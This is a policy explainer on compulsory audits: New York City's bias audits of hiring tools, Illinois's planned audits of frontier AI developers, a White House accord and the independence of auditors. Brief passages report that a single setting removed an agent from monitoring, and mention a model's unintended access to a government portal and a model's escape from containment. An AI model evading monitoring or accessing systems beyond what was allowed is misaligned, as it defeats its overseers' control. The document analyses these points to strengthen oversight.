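Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to obtain an outside bias audit before using certain software to screen job applicants. Local Law 144, which imposes this requirement, was the first law anywhere to make such audits of commercial hiring tools compulsory, and it is the best-documented test of compulsory audits. It specifies what the auditor must calculate but not what results are acceptable. Few employers have published an audit, and the published audits do not show whether hiring has become fairer.

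### What an employer must do

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or a promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it and set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. A vendor can arrange one audit for several customers to share, but each employer remains responsible for making sure the tool has been audited.

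Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the audit's date, the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice, but it does not have to offer them another way to be assessed. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

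### How the impact ratio works

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool passes. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the women's ratio is:

28% ÷ 40% = 0.70

The women in this example would reach 0.80, the four-fifths benchmark used in US employment practice, if 32% of them were selected. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) stress in *Auditing the Audits* that the benchmark is not the legal test for discrimination. Its federal backing may also be weakening. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that, according to a June 2026 federal memo, enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII.

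Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The employer must publish the 0.70, but the law does not require it to fix the tool or stop using it. Discrimination law still applies, so a rejected woman could use the published figure as evidence in a lawsuit.

The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. In small groups, one decision can move the ratio across the benchmark. In a hypothetical audit in DCWP's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women and 215 of 412 white men, the most selected group. The women's ratio is 0.79, but it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more woman.

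Even a fair tool can produce a low ratio by chance. Suppose a tool selects 40% of a very large group of men and gives every woman the same 40% chance. If ten women apply, there is a 38% probability that it selects three or fewer, which puts their ratio at 0.75 or lower. With 100 women, the probability of a ratio below 0.80 falls to about 4%. In large groups, the 0.80 benchmark can miss a real difference. A tool that selects 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,400 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.85, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 600 people.

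Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still report the group's numbers. This avoids publishing some meaningless ratios. But Gerchick and colleagues found that the missing ratios were often those of Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives, so the audits provide the least information about some of the smallest minorities.

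### What the ratio cannot detect

The impact ratio measures which applicants a tool selects, not whether they can do the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would be equally inaccurate for everyone, yet its ratio would be close to a perfect 1.00 in any large group.

The audits do not have to cover disabled, older or pregnant applicants. Software that gave lower scores to people who stammer could still have perfect ratios for sex and race. A lawsuit against Workday alleges that its tools discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026). A Local Law 144 audit would address only the allegation about minority applicants.

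Combining data from different jobs can also hide bias. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men for nursing jobs, and 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men for engineering jobs. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.60 in each job, but 1.00 when the auditor combines the two. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of tools that pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

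For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers often use a much higher cutoff. If 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, the women's rate is 0.92 times the men's. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of them are men, the women's interview rate is 0.43 times the men's.

### What researchers found

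For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The 95% of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. They may not use such a tool, may have decided that their tool is not covered, or may be hiding a bad result, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers of warehouse or restaurant staff.

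Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.80, but this may not mean that the tools were fair, because the published audits are probably a favourable selection. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime. Wright and colleagues report from the same interviews that people in the audit industry believed many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80. Several audit providers had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it, though 16 interviews cannot show how common this is.

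Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. Of these audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.80. This is consistent with the earlier study because a full audit contains about 20 ratios besides those of the most selected groups. If each of these had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.80, 56% of audits would contain at least one that did.

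The larger collection also shows that many of the audits are weak. About 83% lacked data on the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose an audit covers a tool that selected 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 36 out of 150, or 24%, and the ratio would be 0.60.

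Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case, which they accept is unlikely in practice, to the published ratios and found that 70% could have been below 0.80. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure fell to 28%, still high enough to make a published ratio of 0.85 or 0.90 hard to trust.

About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, which the rule allows when there are too few records. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores should produce similar results for every group, whether or not the real tool is biased.

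Other audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules let auditors exclude certain periods if they disclose it, and don't specify how auditors get access to the tool or interpret the evidence.

The law has still made public figures that employers and vendors used to keep private, and it has created a market for audits. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools, even without enforcement. It is unknown whether this helped applicants, because nobody has to audit the recruiters who replaced the software.

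### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

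DCWP checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and where companies posted the results. DCWP did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

Those 32 companies were among the more compliant ones, since researchers had already found audits on their websites. Neither check provides evidence about the employers that posted none.

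DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly deadline and ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to look for violations that nobody had reported. It also would not commit to investigating all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the findings agrees with theirs.

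### Changes in 2026

DCWP now has a more aggressive leader, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Levine, who formerly headed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decisions an early focus and has a larger budget and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public so far.

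The rule seems unchanged, since DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still gives the version that took effect in July 2023. Wider rules may follow. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), the city is working on a broader strategy for AI's effects on workers and consumers.

### Why so few audits appear, and what would recur elsewhere

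The narrow definition excludes many tools. The original proposal would have covered most of them, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Under the final rule, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and experience 25% needs an audit. If it swaps the weights of the score and the interview, it no longer needs one, even though the same tool scores the same people. Only New York uses this weighting test, but California's new rules on automated decisions have a similar gap. Colorado's "materially influences" test is broader.

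Employers also decide for themselves whether they meet the definition, and they need not disclose their decision. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes an interview in which Ben Fichter, co-founder of the audit firm ConductorAI, said many employers argue that their tool does not entirely replace human judgement. Keeping some human judgement does not by itself exempt a tool, but nobody checks employers' decisions.

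The same problem would arise under any law that lets companies classify themselves in private. The EU's AI Act at least makes providers document and register their decision, so a regulator can check it. Self-classification is less of a problem under the state laws on frontier models, whose numerical thresholds cover only a few well-known companies. For hiring tools, Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the regulator before using the tool.

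Missing data would hamper any law that requires comparing groups of people. Many employers do not record applicants' race and sex, and the vendor may hold the technical information the auditor needs. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data requirements and reliability among the problems of building software for these audits. An audit of whether a developer followed its own safety framework would not need data on applicants' race, though it could lack other evidence. New York's law permits audits to pool employers' data, but other legislators can choose not to.

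The misrouted calls are a local problem that DCWP can fix, but relying on complaints fails wherever people cannot see the error, and rejected applicants rarely can. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that it had that power, so waiting for complaints was at least partly the agency's choice.

Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum fine for one continuing violation, which is $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum ratio, and note that no federal safe harbour protects employers that publish. A minimum would give employers with good results a clearer benefit from publishing. But a simple pass mark of 0.80 would fail many fair tools by chance, so legislators would also have to specify how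 large a group must be before its ratio counts.

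## How to audit the developer of a frontier model

From 2028, Illinois will require an audit of a frontier model's developer. The auditor will have to establish whether the developer met its legal duties and followed its own safety framework, but won't have to decide whether the model is safe. This audit is much broader than New York City's, which calculates selection rates for a single hiring tool. Neither California nor New York State has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

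These two questions can have different answers. A developer with a lenient framework can comply in full while its model is dangerous. It can also fail to comply even though its model is harmless, for example because its report on the model omits the list of supported languages that Illinois requires.

### Engagement and scope

Under the Illinois act, a large frontier developer must engage an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer.

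The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028. An auditor who began work that month could check that the framework exists and its safeguards look sensible on paper, but the developer would have no record of following it yet. The act does not specify what period an audit must cover, so the engagement letter should. Six months is a reasonable minimum for a first audit, because it gives the auditor some decisions to examine.

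The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to one section of the act, which covers the framework, the public reports on new models, the regular summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer must write, implement, comply with and publish the framework, and the auditor must check all four. The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds and the security of unreleased weights.

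The duties to report incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would check any promise in the framework about incidents, but need not check whether the developer reported a particular incident to the state on time. To replace Illinois's own scheme, however, a federal scheme must require audits that also cover incident reporting.

Suppose a developer's framework claims that "no unreleased model was used internally before its risk review". The act only requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" in-house. The claim is stricter than the act requires, but the developer has to comply with it once it is in the framework.

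The auditor first has to settle what the claim means. Staff must run a model to test it, so if "used" included testing, every model would break the rule. A sensible definition is any work the model does outside an isolated test environment. A single training run can produce dozens of saved versions, and the auditor and the developer need to agree on which of them count as separate models. They also need to agree whether a review counts from the day it starts or the day someone signs it off. If they leave these points until the evidence is in, the developer will be tempted to choose whichever definitions produce a pass.

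### Evidence and internal controls

Suppose the developer used 200 model versions in-house during the audit period, and staff put four of them to work before anyone had signed off the review. The auditor could pick 25 versions at random and check their paperwork. The probability that the sample contains none of the four is:

(175 × 174 × 173 × 172) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.58

Even a sample of 60 would miss all four 24% of the time. Comparing the two dates by computer for all 200 versions is better, and is practical if the developer's systems record both.

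Which list the auditor starts from matters even more. An auditor who starts from the file of completed reviews will miss any version that was never reviewed, because it won't be in the file. The auditor should start from records of what actually ran, such as logs from the company's computers and employees' accounts, and then check that each version has a matching review.

The act also requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, which are steps meant to prevent or detect a breach. Here the main control might be launch software that won't start a model without an approval number. The auditor can read how the software should work, then ask an engineer to try launching a dummy model without a number. The auditor then checks who can override the block, how often they have done so, and whether every team launches its models through this software. METR's researcher found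 that changing one setting at Anthropic was enough to remove an agent from the monitoring system. A similar gap in launch software would not show up in the logs the auditor relies on.

The assessment must cover whether the developer has appointed senior staff to implement its commitments and given them real power. A job title is weak evidence of that power. An occasion when the responsible executive delayed a launch or was overruled would be better evidence. If 200 reviews never delayed anything, the models may all have been fine, or the reviews may be a formality. Interviews with staff whom the auditor chooses can help to tell which.

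### Findings, redactions and publication

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must also describe and explain any "material deviations" and include any recommendations for improvement. The act defines neither phrase, which leaves much to the auditor's judgement.

In the example, the developer kept its promise for 196 of 200 versions, or 98%. Suppose three of the other four were minor variants whose reviews finished a day late, and the fourth was the company's most capable model, which worked for 19 days with access to the source code before anyone approved it. An auditor who considered what that model could have done in 19 days would report a material deviation, though one who only counted cases might call this substantial compliance. Reporting a material deviation seems more consistent with the purpose of a law about catastrophic risk.

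The report must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their methods and what kind of information they examined. The lead auditor signs it.

Auditors normally show the company a draft. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the company a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, while protecting the auditor from pressure to change the conclusions. The act contains no rules on drafts. It gives the developer 30 days to publish after "receiving the audit report", but sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver it. A long argument over drafts could therefore delay publication by months, so the engagement letter should set a delivery date.

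Within the 30 days, the developer must post a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer writes the summary, so readers should read the report itself.

The developer also makes the redactions. It may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. In the example, it could black out the fourth model's code name and the details of the launch software, but not the mention of the 19 days just because it is embarrassing. The act does not give the auditor the power to reject a redaction or the right to publish the report independently.

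State officials may not be able to check the redactions either. They can see the auditor's report on request, but only "with redactions". But the act also exempts unredacted reports that the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a breach may need other legal powers to see the original.

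The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report "for as long as a frontier model is ...". This period is unclear for a model that never leaves the company, since internal use doesn't count as deployment. The safest course is to keep every report until five years after the company withdraws its last frontier model. The act doesn't require the auditor to keep its working papers, so the contract should.

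### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors could reach the same verdict on the 200 versions after doing very different amounts of work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences visible.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The proposal describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the organisation more fully. The proposal sets this as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors take less for granted at each higher level, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company.

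Auditors should get more access at higher assurance levels, and this access can include records of how the company allocates computing power. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks, and an AAL-2 audit of a whole company would probably take longer.

Applied to the developer's claim about unreleased models, the levels imply roughly the following evidence.

| Level | Evidence about the claim | What the auditor still takes on trust | Likely time and access |
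|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The written policy, the dated review of one or a few models, and usage records that the company extracted | That the company's list of models is complete and the extracts are accurate | Days or weeks, mostly with documents |
| AAL-2 | Usage logs that the auditor extracts and matches to every review; tests of the launch software; interviews with engineers the auditor chose | That the logs cover every computer and nobody altered them | Months, with direct access to systems and staff |
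| AAL-3 | Checks throughout the year, some unannounced; computing records matched to known models; attempts to run a model without leaving a trace | That the company has disclosed all its computers and staff are not working together to hide some | A nearly permanent presence |
| AAL-4 | An account of all the company's computing power, from records the company could not have falsified | Very little, apart from the auditor's own tools | Continuous access to every site and supplier |

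Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally, and the example suggests why. The developer claims that something never happened, but a company determined to deceive could run an unreviewed model on rented computers that don't appear in its logs. To rule this out, an auditor would have to account for all the computing power the company uses and find out what each machine was doing. The records needed for this would also reveal some of the company's most valuable secrets.

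The proposal suggests letting AI tools analyse or summarise information that is too sensitive to show the auditor. The auditor would have to make sure that the company couldn't manipulate the tools. The proposal also calls for funding to develop such methods, and for the leading companies to try out AAL-3 and later AAL-4.

The Illinois act does not use these levels. It gives the auditor a right to non-public material and requires an assessment of the whole company's controls, which resembles AAL-2. But it doesn't require the auditor to extract logs or test software, and an auditor who only read policies and interviewed managers would provide assurance closer to AAL-1. Readers will have to work out the level from the audit report's section on methods.

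The two kinds of audit also cover different dangers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Illinois only requires frameworks to address catastrophic risk, so even a thorough auditor there could have no reason to check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

### The White House accord

While Illinois developers prepare for 2028, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors much sooner. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

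webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
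2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord had no deadlines until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have agreed that by 31 December 2026 they will form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. No date has been set for finishing an audit. SpaceX, which owns xAI, appears in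 the December list in place of xAI.

The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts in January will have little to test against except the company's own intentions, and the phrase "operating as intended" seems to allow this. If a company intends its monitoring to cover only half of its agents, and it does, the auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended.

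| | Illinois audit | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Every large frontier developer | The six that signed |
| What the auditor assesses | Compliance with the act's section on frameworks, and with the developer's own framework | Whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days of receipt | No commitment to publish; reports go to a board committee |
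| Timing | Every year from 2028; no date for finishing | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing and no set frequency |
| Force | Law, which the state's attorney general enforces | Voluntary |

Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Chinese newspaper report *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (新京报, 2026) cites American media as saying that the accord has no mechanism for enforcement or penalties. The task force that negotiated the dates has no statutory authority either, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Even so, it has told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

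In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions of governance open. The accord has two advantages over the Illinois act. Auditors can start work a year earlier, and the commitment on hacking applies regardless of the level of harm. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably falls outside the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident, but it plainly involved a model accessing a system in an unintended way. An auditor under the accord should ask why the controls failed to prevent it.

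A company could meet every deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, giving it a narrow task and showing the report only to the board, so the public may never learn what the auditor found. Until a company publishes the scope of the work, the assurance level and a delivery date, customers can learn almost nothing about its controls from the announcement that it has hired an auditor.

The accord might still gain legal force through Illinois. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own act, and a developer that chooses the substitute and then fails to meet it breaks Illinois law. The accord would not qualify in its present form, because a substitute must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois, and the four layers include none. The signatories acknowledged that it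 may make sense to turn their commitments into law over time.

### When a finding expires

An audit describes a company as it was when the auditor looked. Suppose the Illinois auditor stops collecting evidence on 30 June 2028 and delivers the report on 31 August, and the developer publishes it on 30 September. If the next audit follows the same calendar, the 2028 report will remain the latest until 30 September 2029, when its evidence will be 15 months old. A developer that starts using 200 new versions a year will have added about 50 between the end of evidence collection and publication, and about 250 by the time the next report appears.

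Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. For example, an August 2026 audit of OpenAI's containment would have been out of date by November, because the company changed its controls after the September escape.

Their remedy is to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when a key condition fails. For the claim about unreleased models, the auditor could write that the finding covers versions used up to 30 June 2028. Readers could rely on it after that date only while the launch software still blocks unapproved models and every team still uses it. If a research group moved in July to a new computing cluster with its own launch software, the finding would immediately lapse for that group, but the auditor's conclusions about the board committee could stand.

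Different parts of a company need checking at different intervals. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review every year may be enough. Settings and the behaviour of the public interface can change overnight, so Brundage and colleagues want them monitored automatically. Between these two frequencies, they recommend a new review after a major event such as a release or a serious incident.

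Other events that should prompt at least a partial review include a large jump in a model's abilities, wider permissions for agents inside the company, a weaker safety framework, and the departure of the executive who could stop a launch. Each could undermine a specific conclusion of the audit, so the auditor can usually repeat one part of the work instead of starting again. If every change required a full audit, a developer that changes its models every week would always be under audit, and scarce auditors would spend their time on trivial updates.

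The Illinois act has no such triggers for an audit. A developer that suffers a serious incident the day after its report appears can leave the report on its website unchanged until the next one. The developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with its reasons, and report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it deploys it, so an attentive reader would learn of some changes. But these duties don't reveal changes to internal models or monitoring software. The auditor therefore needs a contract that requires the developer to report those changes, and the right to announce publicly that a finding no longer holds.

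## Keeping auditors independent and competent

In most audit markets, including the one Illinois is creating, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who announces that a finding no longer holds may lose the client. Rules that only forbid false reports have a poor record. The best evidence on what works better comes from Indian factories, where false pollution readings fell by about 80% after researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and had other people check their work.

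### How a company can shop for a pass

A company doesn't have to bribe anyone. Suppose a developer's controls have a serious fault, and any auditor it might hire has an 80% chance of catching it. With one auditor, the developer passes 20% of the time. If it can get preliminary opinions from three auditors and publish only the kindest, it fails only when all three catch the fault. Its chance of passing is:

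1 − 0.8³ = 1 − 0.512 ≈ 49%

This assumes that the auditors miss faults independently. If all three use the same checklist and always miss the same things, the chance stays at 20%.

Shopping for a lenient auditor is even cheaper when the developer knows the auditors' reputations. Suppose the three auditors catch the fault 95%, 80% and 60% of the time. A developer that knows this can hire the third, pay for only one audit and pass 40% of the time. If someone else picked the auditor at random, the developer would pass about 22% of the time. The strictest auditor also loses every client that has a problem to hide.

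The EU's AI Act makes it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A company applying to a notified body must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another one, and notified bodies must tell each other about refusals. But a company can still choose a body with a reputation for leniency.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a more thorough remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, rules there had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from a firm they hired and paid. The rules looked strict, requiring audit teams to get a new certificate every two years and barring firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose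 its certificate.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around two cities. They randomly placed about half the plants in a new system for two years and left the others in the old one. The new system had four parts:

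1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these visits "backchecks".
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

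Near the end, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, compared with about 5% in the new system.

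A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the experimenters' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

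Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the result. The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, which makes it harder to tell which of them mattered. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped on its own, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Some false reporting continued. In the new system, 39% of auditors' soot and dust readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

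Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, each plant pays a fixed price, and software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence who audits a plant.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's earlier rules on auditor rotation and decertification, which resemble the safeguards legislators usually try first, had not prevented widespread false reporting. Similar rules could also fail for any kind of AI audit.

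Assigning auditors and rechecking their work would suit audits that produce comparable numbers for many companies, such as New York City's bias audits. The city could choose each company's auditor and have its own staff recompute a random fifth of the impact ratios from the raw data. If an auditor falsified ten ratios, the staff would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of recomputing at least one of them.

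Audits of frontier developers are harder to back-check. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, whereas two competent readings of the same chimney should roughly agree. Each developer also has only one compulsory audit a year, so back-checking a random 20% of audits would reach a given developer about once every five years. Repeating part of every audit would work better. In the earlier example of 200 model versions, a second team could match the logs and reviews for 40 of them and rerun some tests on preserved copies of the models. Paying auditors for accuracy would make sense for these parts, but not for the overall verdict.

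Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all measuring the same pollutants by the same methods. A random draw among AI evaluators might send a team of biologists to judge a company's computer security. A regulator could instead draw from a shortlist of teams qualified for the job.

The last difference is that Gujarat's audit reports went to a regulator that could act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants, so their owners had reason to fear an honest audit. A company has much less to fear from an honest audit that goes only to its own board, as under the White House accord.

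### Two failures and the reforms that followed

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. When a member of Andersen's internal standards group objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

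Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling several kinds of consulting to companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, and made the lead audit partner step aside after five years. It also created a board to oversee auditors. But the audited company still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of compulsory rotation of audit firms, which Congress did not adopt.

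The second failure involved a notified body, the same kind of assessor that the AI Act relies on. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. The notified body, Germany's TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system and inspected it regularly. But it announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the silicone, and it did not test the implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received the implants.

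In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The Medical Device Regulation of the same year now requires them to visit without warning at least once every five years and to test samples. A lead auditor should normally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. National and EU experts also examine notified bodies more closely before designation.

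Andersen had strong financial reasons to give in to its client. At PIP, the certifier's method was as much to blame as its financial interest. Staff hid silicone before each visit, so even a certifier with no financial interest could have missed it. Independence rules would also not expose an AI developer that ran unreviewed models on computers the auditor never saw.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Pressure it removes | Pressure that remains |
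|---|---|---|
| Ban on other financial ties, as in Illinois | The auditor can't gain from the developer's share price or from a favourable result | The developer picks the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year |
| Refusing payment, as METR does | The auditor has no fee to lose | The developer can withhold access next time |
| Pooled funding with assigned auditors, as in Gujarat | The developer can't reward or replace the auditor | Whoever runs the pool can favour some auditors |
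| Rotation | Auditor and client have less time to grow close, and a successor may expose poor work | The developer can choose a gentler successor |
| Cooling-off periods | The auditor can't move straight into a job with the client | The auditor may still hope for a job later |

In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes the necessary exception for payment for the audit itself. An auditor can therefore depend on one developer for most of its income without breaking the rule.

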